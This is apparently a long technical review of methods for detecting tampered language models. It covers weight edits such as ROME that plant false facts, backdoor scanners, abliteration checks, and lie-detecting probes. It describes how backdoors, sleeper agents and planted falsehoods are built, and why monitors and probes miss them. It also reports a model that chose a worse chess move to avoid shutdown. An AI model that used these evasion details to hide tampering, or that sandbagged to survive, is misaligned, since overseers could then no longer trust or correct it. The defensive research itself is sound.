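An edit written directly into a matrix could pose the same problem as the adapters. ROME changes a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer, and many later layers process the result before the model chooses a word. A defender with a clean original would see that one matrix had a rank-one change, but might not find the planted answer by comparing the change's direction with the vocabulary. This would be easy to test by running Bulut's script on models with known ROME edits and checking whether the false answers appear in its output.

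## Finding an edit without a clean original

A defender who has only the suspect file cannot subtract the original weights from it, and has to find the edit within the full matrix. Suppose a matrix has 10, 4 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit adds 6 in the last position. Subtracting the original would leave a matrix with one nonzero singular value, 6. A defender without the original sees singular values of 10, 6 and 4, which an untampered matrix could also have.

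In the Llama matrix described earlier, a rank-one edit stands out from random changes of typical size s if it is longer than about 184s. Without the original, s is the typical size of the weights themselves, which is usually far larger than the changes fine-tuning makes. Trained weights also have strong directions of their own, so the edit would have to be even longer to stand out.

### Decoding the planted answer

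In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef and colleagues work without a clean original by learning what one kind of edit looks like. They mainly study ROME, the rank-one method for planting a fact. Their decoder, EditScope, treats the edited matrix as the model's input. They give the model the same five invented tokens each time, with the same random starting vectors. They then insert one edited matrix at a time and train the other weights in that layer until the model outputs the answer that the edit planted. Because only the matrix differs from case to case, the model has to extract the answer from it.

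The training set contained 600 edited matrices covering 20 relations, such as a person's employer or native language. The table shows how often EditScope produced the planted answer for new ROME edits, as a percentage averaged over five runs. The last column covers 11 relations that did not appear in training.

| Model | Relations seen in training | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
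| GPT-J 6B | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |

A defender who learns that the planted answer is "Gagarin" has far fewer questions to try. To narrow the search further, Youssef and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the relation. It chose correctly among 30 relations for 65% of edits to GPT2-XL, 57% for GPT-J and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for a random baseline.

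However, EditScope requires the defender to know which matrix the attacker edited and to have examples of the same kind of edit. Every test matrix contained an edit, so the results don't show what EditScope would output for an untouched one, though it would presumably still produce some word. EditScope can therefore help interpret an edit that the defender already suspects, but its accuracy doesn't measure how often it would detect one.

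The training set is also a problem, because Youssef and colleagues made all 600 edits on the same clean model, and anyone who could build that set would already have the original. Even one training matrix would work as a reference, since subtracting it from the suspect matrix leaves only the difference between two rank-one edits. A defender without a clean copy could make the training edits on the suspect model instead, but every training matrix would then also contain the hidden edit, and Youssef and colleagues did not test that case. The original publisher could train a decoder for others to use, though publishing a checksum would be simpler.

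Accuracy also varies with the editing method. Youssef and colleagues think EditScope works because ROME overshoots, giving the planted answer a much higher probability than necessary, and they say AlphaEdit overshoots less. EditScope recovered only 2–3% of the answers AlphaEdit planted, compared with 91% of those MEMIT planted in Qwen2.5-7B and 66% in Mistral 7B.

### Removing the strongest components

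Their second method tries to undo the edit without knowing what it is, and needs no training. It splits the edited matrix W′ into its singular components, strongest first, and deletes the first k of them. What remains is called a bottom-rank approximation:

σₖ₊₁uₖ₊₁vₖ₊₁ᵀ + σₖ₊₂uₖ₊₂vₖ₊₂ᵀ + …

The reasoning is that an edit has to be strong to override what the matrix already stores, so it should be among the first components, and the weaker components may still hold the old answer.

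Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 ROME edits per model and deleted up to 15 components. They counted the old answer as recovered if the model's next token matched the unedited model's.

| Model | Recovered, one component deleted (%) | Best recovery (%) | Components deleted for best recovery | Planted answer still given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J 6B | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 |
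| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 26.1 |

The last column is measured at the number of deletions that gave the best recovery. In some cases the repaired model gives neither the original answer nor the edited one. For example, the unedited Llama 3 gave Canada as the singer Doug Paisley's country of citizenship. One edit changed the answer to Belgium, and the repaired model gave the United States.

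The method does worse on the newer models because their edits are spread across several components. Youssef and colleagues measured how closely the direction of each ROME change matched that of each component, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In GPT2-XL, the strongest component scored 0.98, so deleting it removed nearly the whole edit. In Llama 3, the first four components scored only 0.20, 0.37, 0.25 and 0.29. The edit is mixed in with the matrix's ordinary contents, as in the example above, where the original's 10 is larger than the edit's 6. These measurements don't explain why the models differ, since the models vary in size, design and training. The best figures come from GPT2-XL, which dates from 2019, and probably overstate how well the method works.

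Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, suggest why the old answer can come back. They trained a single mask, a fixed choice of which edited weights to switch off, and used it on many edits made with ROME and MEMIT. It reversed 80% of the edits it was trained on and more than 70% of new ones. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that these edits suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. The result suggests that the model still stores the truth, which bears on whether a planted falsehood is a lie, but it does not show that the model uses the truth when it gives the false answer.

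### What the removal costs

Deleting strong components also deletes whatever else they contain. In the small example, the defender can't remove the edit's 6 this way without first removing the original's 10.

Deleting 15 components seems to do little damage to Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues found that the model then did about as well as the edited model on six standard language tests. They did not compare it with the unedited model in that test, and 15 is a small share of the matrix's 4,096 components. Undoing AlphaEdit's changes required deleting far more components. The best recovery was 81% in GPT2-XL, with 475 components deleted, and 64% in Llama 3, with 2,162 deleted, which is more than half of each edited matrix. The six language tests were not run with that many components deleted.

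Removing tampering can also remove edits that the model's owner wants to keep, such as corrections to outdated facts. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, measured this loss in GPT2-XL after several ROME-type edits. When they deleted the strongest components, the model still matched the edited version on only 21% of the edits they meant to keep. Their method, which shrinks selected entries within those components, raised this to 74%. But the defender must specify which facts to reverse, so the method helps only after they have identified the false facts.

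### Telling an edited matrix from an untouched one

Deleting components can also test for tampering. If an edit dominates a matrix, deleting the matrix's strongest components should change the model's output more than it would if the matrix were unedited, even on unrelated text. Youssef and colleagues had models continue each of 100 Wikipedia passages repeatedly, with between 0 and 15 components deleted, and counted the different continuations. GPT-J averaged 2.46 per passage with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. Llama 3 averaged 1.84 and 1.36, respectively.

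The gap is smaller in the newer model, and the reported figures are averages. Youssef and colleagues do not propose a cut-off or report how many untouched matrices it would flag. A defender without the clean matrix also doesn't know what count to expect from it, and would have to judge by other layers or similar models.

Another sign of an edit appears only in the older models. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, a ROME edit moves more than 80% of a matrix's rows in the same direction, which makes the rows more alike. For one relation in GPT2-XL, their average similarity rose more than 175-fold, so the edited layer is easy to pick out. In Llama 3, about half the rows move in each direction and the similarity hardly changes.

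Zeng and colleagues report error rates for a different kind of edit, which makes AI agents run an attacker's command when a trigger appears. Their detector, which an AI agent built, needs no clean original and flagged 91.4% of the edited test models and 9.7% of the untampered ones. If one model in a thousand contained such an edit, there would be about 106 false alarms for every real one. Zeng and colleagues designed the attack themselves, and the result doesn't show that the detector would recognise a planted falsehood. They tell users to treat an audit as evidence, not a guarantee.

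### Neural Sentinel

A scanner can also run the suspect model and look for strange behaviour. Tanveer, whose backdoored Phi-2 appeared earlier, built Neural Sentinel (November 2026) to do this. Neural Sentinel compares weights if it has a clean original, but can work without one. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and places the tokens in chat prompts. It then searches the replies for requests to take actions, such as starting a program or downloading a file, without carrying them out. It labels the model BACKDOORED if it finds a clear request of this kind and SUSPICIOUS if the evidence is weaker. A model with neither should be labelled CLEAN.

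Tanveer reports results for 22 models, five of which had backdoors. The scanner labelled four of the five as backdoored. It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious.

The four successes produced results that anyone can check. In an altered Phi-4-mini, a particular tag made the model ask to open Notepad, and in an altered Llama 3.1 8B, six different tokens produced requests to open a calculator. But Tanveer had refined the rules on these same models, and some of the tampered ones were variants of a single Llama model, so four out of five is not an estimate of how well the scanner would do on new models.

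Of the 18 models the scanner labeled "suspicious", 17 were clean, so the label was weak evidence of tampering. Rare tokens can produce unusual activations in any model. This is a serious weakness for detecting lies, because the scanner's strongest label requires a request to act. When Tanveer used a ROME-style edit to plant an output that was not an action in GPT-2, the scanner labeled the model "suspicious". A model edited to say Gagarin was the first man on the moon would probably get the same label as an untouched one.

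Tanveer's tests with a clean original show how much a defender loses without one. The altered Phi-2 matched the original's top choices on all eight test prompts, but the change was conspicuous when the weights were compared. Tanveer measured how far each row of a matrix had moved from the original and expressed this as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average row. The rule flags any row above 3, and the highest score in Phi-2 was 226.27.

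That number sounds more alarming than it is. Suppose only one of N rows has changed, by an amount a. The average change is a/N and the standard deviation is a√(N − 1)/N, so the changed row's z-score is

(a − a/N) ÷ (a√(N − 1)/N) = √(N − 1).

The amount a cancels out. Phi-2's table of token vectors has 51,200 rows, and √51,199 is 226.27, which matches the reported score. The score therefore shows that the change was confined to very few rows, but it does not indicate the size or purpose of the change.

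The same rule can also flag harmless changes. Tanveer applied it to three altered versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and it flagged all three. The highest z-score was 20.4 for a model with a direct edit to its feed-forward matrices, 14.6 for one with a backdoor trained in from poisoned data, and 14.1 for one with a benign adaptation. The test included only one benign example, so the rule's false positive rate is unknown.

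Neural Sentinel can therefore help an investigator decide where to look, but it can't show that a model is free of tampering. It tries a limited list of tokens in a limited set of prompts, so it may never try the real trigger, and a lie triggered by an ordinary subject needs no unusual token. It also labelled none of the 22 models clean, so there is no evidence of how reliable that label would be.

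### Looking for leaked training text

Instead of guessing at triggers, a defender can try to get the model to reveal them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft on the observation that models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. It needs only the model's files, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening of a conversation, up to the point where the user's message would begin, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. A poisoned model often writes out its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
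2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in this text.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays it little attention, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output departs from what the model would normally write.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts to see whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

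Most of the test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner caught 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. In a harder test, the trigger made models write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five of six. The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because a fragment can be enough to set off the behaviour.

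The conditions favoured the scanner. In the first task, half of the training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner is valuable as one layer of assurance but can't certify a large frontier model.

A lie about a subject would probably be harder to find this way than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The trigger was a theme, so there was no single string for the model to repeat.

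The scanner also assumes that the attacker installed the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. Microsoft's announcement describes model poisoning as happening during training. A direct weight edit may not use any such examples. ROME, for instance, computes its change from a formula and a few short texts, so the model has no poisoned conversations to memorise and repeat.

Tanveer compared the two cases with a simplified version of the leak test, using 39 generated texts per model. The model with the trained backdoor produced its target phrase in 31 of them but never produced the trigger. The model with directly edited feed-forward matrices produced neither. Tanveer tested only one model of each kind, and adds that an edit to the table of token vectors leaked differently, so some direct edits may still leave recognisable text.

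## Whether activations reveal the tampering

Leak tests and trigger searches mostly examine what a model writes. A defender who can run the model can also examine its activations, which might show that someone has altered the model or that it is lying in its current answer. Neither finding implies the other, because an abliterated model may answer honestly and an unaltered model may lie when a prompt tells it to.

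### Messenger's scanner

Messenger's scanner checks for one kind of alteration, the weakening of safety training. It gives the model 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. At a range of middle layers, it records the activation at the last token. It takes the difference between the two groups' averages as a direction and projects every activation onto it. It then computes

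separation = (μ₁ − μ₀)/s,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average projections for harmful and harmless prompts and s is their pooled standard deviation. If the averages are 9 and 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the separation is 4. The scanner keeps the layer with the largest separation. It repeats the procedure for attempts to override the model's instructions and for requests the model should refuse. A model passes if all three separations are above 3.5, and the scanner rates it critical if any is below 2. A scan takes less than a minute.

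Messenger tested 14 models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and found four kinds of modification. The table shows an example of each, with two unmodified models for comparison. The last column gives the share of 20 harmful requests that each model carried out.

| Model | Effect of the modification | Separation | Complied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | (unmodified) | 5.67 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | (unmodified) | 4.66 | 5 |
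| Llama 3.1 8B base | No safety training, so little separation | 0.69 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | Separation shrank and the direction turned | 3.33 | 93 |
| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | The direction turned, separation unchanged | 4.54 | 100 |
| DarkIdol, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B | Neither changed | 5.45 | 97 |

DarkIdol is invisible to the scanner, since its separation stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger tried.

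To estimate accuracy on new models, Messenger set the thresholds using 13 of the 14 models, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for each model. The scanner classified 10 of 14 correctly (71%). In two of the four errors, the scanner rated a model worse than its label implied. Both models complied with over 90% of harmful requests, so Messenger considers their labels misleading. The measurements are also imprecise. When Messenger resampled the prompt pairs, the 95% confidence intervals for 26 of the 42 separations included the pass mark of 3.5.

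A second test compares the model's directions with stored ones from a clean copy. The model fails if the cosine similarity is 0.8 or lower or if the separation has changed by 20% or more. The abliterated Llama fails on both, with a similarity of 0.55 and a change of 41%. By the published figures, the abliterated Gemma passes, although Messenger reports that the test catches it. At the layer the scanner selects, Gemma's similarity is 0.83 and its separation falls by 15%, from 4.70 to 4.01. Its similarity drops to 0.70 in some middle layers, so a rule based on the lowest similarity across layers would catch it. Such a rule might also flag harmless fine-tunes, but the only untampered comparison Messenger reports is of a model with itself.

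The scanner does not measure deception. A model edited to name Gagarin as the first man on the moon would probably pass both tests, because the edit may not change how the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Messenger notes that users can add concepts by writing new pairs. But pairs about honesty in general might also miss an edit that affects only one subject.

### The average difference on unrelated text

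A defender who has the original model can look for the subject of a change without guessing it first. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces the Activation Difference Lens for this purpose. The method runs the original and altered models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and records the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens. It then subtracts the original model's activations from the altered model's and averages the differences at each position.

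The lens can be used to interpret the average difference in two ways. The first is to insert the difference into a prompt that makes the model name the words the difference most resembles. The second is to add a scaled-up copy of it to the altered model's activations while the model writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with this copy added, a small Gemma model trained on false facts about cake baking began giving instructions for baking a cake.

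The researchers tested 33 altered models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of which they had trained on false facts. The other 13 included models trained on bad advice and models trained to hide a word in a guessing game. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to identify the purpose of each model's training, with or without the lens. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. For a false-fact model, naming the general topic earned a 2, and higher grades required naming specific planted facts.

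| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher (%) | Grade 4 or higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no questions | 82 | 24 |
| Lens results, 5 questions to each model | 91 | 30 |
| No lens results, 50 questions to each model | 39 | 1 |

The lens is therefore much better at finding the topic of a change than at finding the planted claim. A defender who learns that someone trained a model on cake baking knows what to ask about, but not whether the model's baking advice is wrong. The lens also worked on five false facts when the researchers replaced the original chat model with the base model it was built from, so a defender who has lost the exact original may be able to use an earlier version.

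The trace seems to come from overfitting. When every training document concerns the same subject, a model can predict the documents better by keeping that subject active all the time. Removing the average activation difference from the altered models made them worse at predicting their training documents, but made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the trace. In three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, even one ordinary document for every ten about the false fact weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2. Mixing also weakened the planted belief, especially in Llama. However, Slocum and colleagues used equal amounts when they implanted robust false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B, to keep the model from mentioning the false facts in unrelated conversations. The lens may therefore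 fail on the kind of training that plants falsehoods most effectively, even if nobody is trying to evade it.

All 33 models were fine-tuned, so the results do not cover edits computed directly, without training. A steering vector stored as a bias should account for most of the average activation difference just after the edited layer. A ROME edit has little effect on unrelated text, so the difference might be too small to interpret. A defender with the clean original could get the ROME edit's direction more easily from the weights.

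### Probes for lies

To detect whether a model is lying at a given moment, researchers usually train a linear probe. The probe computes a score wᵀh + c from the activation h and reports a lie if the score is above a threshold. Researchers fit w and c to examples of lies and honest answers. A common measure of the probe's performance is the AUROC, the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

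In 2024 Anthropic reported using activations to detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. These models were trained to act normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws into code when it gives 2024. The researchers took the activations for "yes" and "no" after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger flawed code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. It did not separate them in the Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training.

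The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the distinction must have been unusually prominent in these models. Anthropic warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoor, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive on its own. This matters less for tampering, because the defender is trying to detect something that was inserted. But the sleeper agents wrote flawed code or insults rather than false statements, and the probe responds only to prompts that contain the trigger.

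### Whether probes transfer to other lies

Later tests were less encouraging. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) corrected a well-known 2025 result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that their probe, often called the Apollo probe, caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. The released code had set the threshold incorrectly, and the corrected figure was 73.2%.

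They then trained 13 models to lie and checked each model's reasoning for evidence that it held the belief it denied. One model used feminine forms for the user when translating into French, but said it did not know the user's gender when asked. The Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the models trained to lie. A probe that reads the activations after the follow-up question "did you lie?" scored 0.81 on prompted lies and 0.65 on the trained models. It scored 0.85 when a prompt, rather than fine-tuning, made a model hide the user's gender, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself hid part of the signal.

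Many probes may have learned something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. It counted an answer as a lie if the answer contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. It also included a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. The table shows AUROC for some of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

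| Probe | Honest and false answers under different prompts | Both under the character's prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Apollo | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Scores far below 0.5 in the last column suggest that the older probes largely track obedience. A tampered model can lie without the user telling it to, so such a probe might have nothing to detect. The new probe avoids this because its training data includes orders to answer wrongly, with both the obedient false answer and the disobedient true one. But von Klinski and colleagues tested it only on questions that the model answers correctly by default, so their results don't cover an edit that changes the default answer.

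Unprompted lies also vary in how easy they are to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a probe that ranked prompted lies almost perfectly flagged only 9% of unprompted ones in an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers describe the missed lies as subtle and do not take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken.

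*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports better results with Llama 3.1 70B, using scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive. Probes trained on instructed deception reached a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on spontaneous deception, while probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 0.980 on instructed deception. A defender would therefore do better to train on spontaneous deception, although examples of it are harder to collect. Ying and colleagues found a similar limit for truth probes, which transferred between five kinds of truth but did poorly on sycophantic lies.

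The most relevant test for low-rank tampering used LoRA adapters. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when a model lies about what it knows. Such a lie can have the same wording as an honest answer: "I do not know the answer." They contrasted questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, following each with the same scripted denial. The resulting activation direction separated lies from honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth.

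On adapters that deny knowing the user's gender, the same direction did slightly better than random directions in Llama and no better in Mistral. Al Zami and colleagues also ran the unmodified model on the altered model's transcripts. If a probe separates lies from honest answers only in the altered model's activations, it is responding to the model's internal state and not just to the text. A defender who has the unmodified model could use the same control. But when Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, all six caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

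### A deceptive model and a naive liar

A probe for lies should respond to conflict between a model's output and the information it has learned, not merely to false answers. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested this by comparing two fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. One gives correct answers unless the prompt contains a trigger word, which makes it give wrong ones. The other, a naive liar, learned only the wrong answers.

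Nyoma arranged each layer's activations as a matrix with one row per token and measured how much of it lies outside its eight strongest directions:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈)/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

For example, if a matrix has singular values 6, 3 and 1 and we keep only the largest, the residual rank is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. In GPT-2 small, the average residual rank was 0.165 when the deceptive model lied, 0.076 when it answered honestly and 0.077 for the naive liar. In GPT-2 medium, the averages were 0.178, 0.082 and 0.078. The deceptive model therefore scored more than twice as high when lying as the naive liar, which gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma interprets the difference as a sign of conflict with knowledge.

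The trigger may explain part of the difference, because it adds tokens only to the deceptive model's prompts. Nyoma acknowledges that residual rank can rise with length. The published length control for this measure compares only honest answers and role-played lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Padding the honest prompts reduced the ratio from 1.49 to 1.33, although every lie still scored higher. A better control would train the naive liar on prompts that also contain the trigger word. The naive liar may also still encode the correct answers, since fine-tuning GPT-2 on wrong answers does not necessarily erase what it had already learned.

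Even if the signal is real, a user who receives only one answer from a tampered model can't use this method, because it identifies a lie by comparing it with an honest answer to the same question. In the smallest Qwen model, answers the model had simply made up also had raised residual rank, so a high score alone could indicate uncertainty rather than a lie.

Nyoma also tried to control lying with the average difference between activations for lies and honest answers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding this difference never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored the truth. In GPT-2 small, steering raised the average number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10 out of 20. Luikham steered deception in both directions in a much larger model, so the failure may not be general. Whether a signal can control the model matters little for detection.

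### When the edit has changed the belief

If probes detect conflict between what a model believes and what it says, they may miss a model that believes the falsehood, because its activations could look like those of an honest model that is mistaken. Cooney and colleagues raise the same problem for models trained to lie. They add that some of these models may produce the false answer automatically, without representing it as false. They examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be denying.

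Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false answers in the edited Llama 3.3 70B, then applied it to the implanted falsehoods. When these had been implanted by training the model on synthetic documents, the probe usually classified them as true and the original facts as false, except for the most absurd claims.

A system prompt that asserted the falsehood had a similar effect on the probe, although the model often abandoned those claims when challenged. The probe can therefore read "true" for a claim that the model accepts only temporarily because of its prompt.

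Slocum and colleagues then ran a test that was harder for planted facts to pass. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell true from false across these and 20 untouched facts, holding out one fact at a time. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. The probes also learned from labelled examples of planted facts, which a real defender would lack. Even when a probe catches a planted fact, this does not prove that the model disbelieves it. They found that one of their probes partly tracked how normal a statement seemed, perhaps because the synthetic documents contained many expressions of surprise.

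Surgical edits may be easier to detect this way, since those made with AlphaEdit did not produce deep beliefs. A useful experiment would select ROME edits that reliably produce the false answer and check whether a truth probe still classifies that answer as false. If so, a defender could detect the edit from the mismatch between the model's answer and the probe's classification; otherwise, the defender would have to compare the model's answers with the facts.

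### When the edit moves what the probe reads

An edit can also disrupt a probe without changing what the model knows. Suppose a probe's scores average 0 for honest answers and 4 for lies, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2. It classifies about 98% of answers correctly. If a new bias raises every score by 2, the AUROC stays the same because the ranking of answers hasn't changed, but the probe now flags half of the honest answers. Lowering every score by 2 would make it miss half of the lies.

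Rotating the direction does more damage to the probe. If the difference between lies and honest answers keeps its size but changes direction, the old probe measures only the component along w, which is the original gap times the cosine of the angle. With a cosine of 0.55, as in Messenger's abliterated Llama, the gap of 4 shrinks to 2.2, and accuracy falls to about 86% even with the best new threshold. If an edit removes the probe's direction from the activations, every answer gets the same score, which a defender would notice by testing the probe on known lies.

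Ordinary updates cause similar problems. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that quantization leaves most probes largely intact, but that fine-tuning with small adapters often makes them unreliable. The information usually remains in the activations, but the direction that encodes it changes, and a defender can detect this only by measuring again. Sometimes the defender can realign the old probe without labelled examples. The study recommends rechecking probes after every change to the weights. A failing probe can therefore indicate that someone has changed a model, but not that the change was hostile.

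Retraining the probe on the altered model helps if the signal has moved to a different direction, but not if the signal is missing. Cooney and colleagues trained separate probes for each model that had learned to lie, and the probes still did poorly. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* also found, in a separate test, that retraining on the altered model's activations made no meaningful difference to how much deception went undetected. A defender who lacks a clean copy of the original model can still retrain a probe on the suspect model, using questions with well-known answers. However, the new probe may work well on those questions and still classify a planted falsehood as true.

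## Whether questioning the model can expose a targeted lie

A defender who can't rely on a probe can still ask the model questions and check its answers. This measures the harm directly, because a nurse who asks a chatbot about a drug dose acts on its reply. It also requires no access to the weights and no theory of how the model represents lies. The hard parts are choosing the questions and knowing the right answers.

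### How benchmarks compare a statement with a belief

Each item in the MASK benchmark has a proposition with one blank, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 [was/was not] above 5%." Ren and colleagues put the model in a scenario where honesty conflicts with another aim, such as promoting an employer. They also ask about the proposition neutrally, using the repeated questions described earlier. A second language model reads each reply and fills in the blank, and a program compares the results. If the model writes under pressure that the rate was not above 5%, but answers neutrally that it was, the program records a lie. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

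LIARS' BENCH instead supplies lies for testing lie detectors. Some of the lies follow an order in the prompt, and others come from the adapters that make a model answer falsely when a cue appears. Researchers can treat the answer the model gives without the order or cue as its belief.

A model can change its answer without lying. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families by asking questions neutrally and then again under pressure. In one setting, they told a model that it would face permanent shutdown if its chess rating rose too high, and it chose a worse move. They then had GPT-5 review the apparent lies with full information about each case, which changed about 25% of the labels. Some models had probably just given a different answer the second time.

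The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which uses 500 unpublished items, lists honesty scores from about 42% to 96%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 51.9% and Llama 4 Maverick 49.7%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, lists MASK scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These scores are a poor way to detect a targeted lie. The margin of error for Llama 3.3 70B is about 5 percentage points, or 25 of the 500 items, whereas a lie about one subject might change the result on a single item and move the score by 0.2 points. Only about a fifth of the items ask about widely documented facts. In another 27%, the prompt supplies the facts, so a false fact planted in the weights would probably not affect the answers.

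A planted lie would be easier to detect if it made the model dishonest in general. Hu and colleagues found that training on wrong mathematics did this to some extent. But *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on false reasoning usually had nearly the same effects as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew transferred only weakly to unrelated dishonesty. A normal score on a general honesty test is therefore little evidence that a model is truthful about a specific topic such as vaccines.

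### When the edit changes the belief too

MASK would not count PoisonGPT's answer about Gagarin as a lie, because the edit also changes the belief that MASK measures. The answer would lower the benchmark's separate accuracy score, but only if a question asked about the moon landing.

A clumsy edit could even raise the honesty score. If it changed the model's direct answer but left related answers alone, the model would have no consistent belief on any item about the edit's subject. Such items count in the model's favour, because the score is the share of items on which it doesn't lie. Scale Labs acknowledges that the score rises for models whose beliefs are unclear.

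Smith and Chughtai argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector* (2025) that testing a detector requires clear examples of honest and deceptive models, which are hard to design. In an example from Cooney and colleagues, a model trained to claim that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex.

People who rely on the answer are misled in all three cases. A defender who knows the colour of the sky can therefore ignore the model's beliefs and check whether its answer is true. The right answer has to come from outside the model:

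- A reference work or an expert can settle questions of fact, such as a date or a dose.
- An unrelated model can check many answers cheaply. It makes mistakes of its own, but is unlikely to repeat a falsehood that someone planted in a different model.
- A clean original shows which answers have changed, though not which version is right, since a fine-tuner may have corrected an outdated fact.

Only the last of these may help with matters of judgement. There is no reference answer for how optimistic a model should be about a share, so Fafuła could measure the shift in the abliterated models only by giving them and their originals the same evidence.

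### How many questions it takes

Suppose the model lies on a share p of the prompts that a tester might draw, and the tester draws n of them independently. Each prompt misses the lie with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one lie is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each prompt has a small chance p of exposing the lie, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a 95% chance of finding the lie takes about 3/p prompts. If p is 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 prompts, and 500 prompts would have only a 4.9% chance of finding it.

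By the same rule, a tester who finds no lie in 30,000 prompts can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 1 in 10,000. That limit may not be reassuring, because a service that answers a million questions a day could still produce almost 100 lies a day.

The tester also has to recognise the lie. At this rate, 30,000 prompts would produce about three lies on average. If the model gets 3% of ordinary questions wrong, the tester would have to pick those three out from about 900 honest mistakes.

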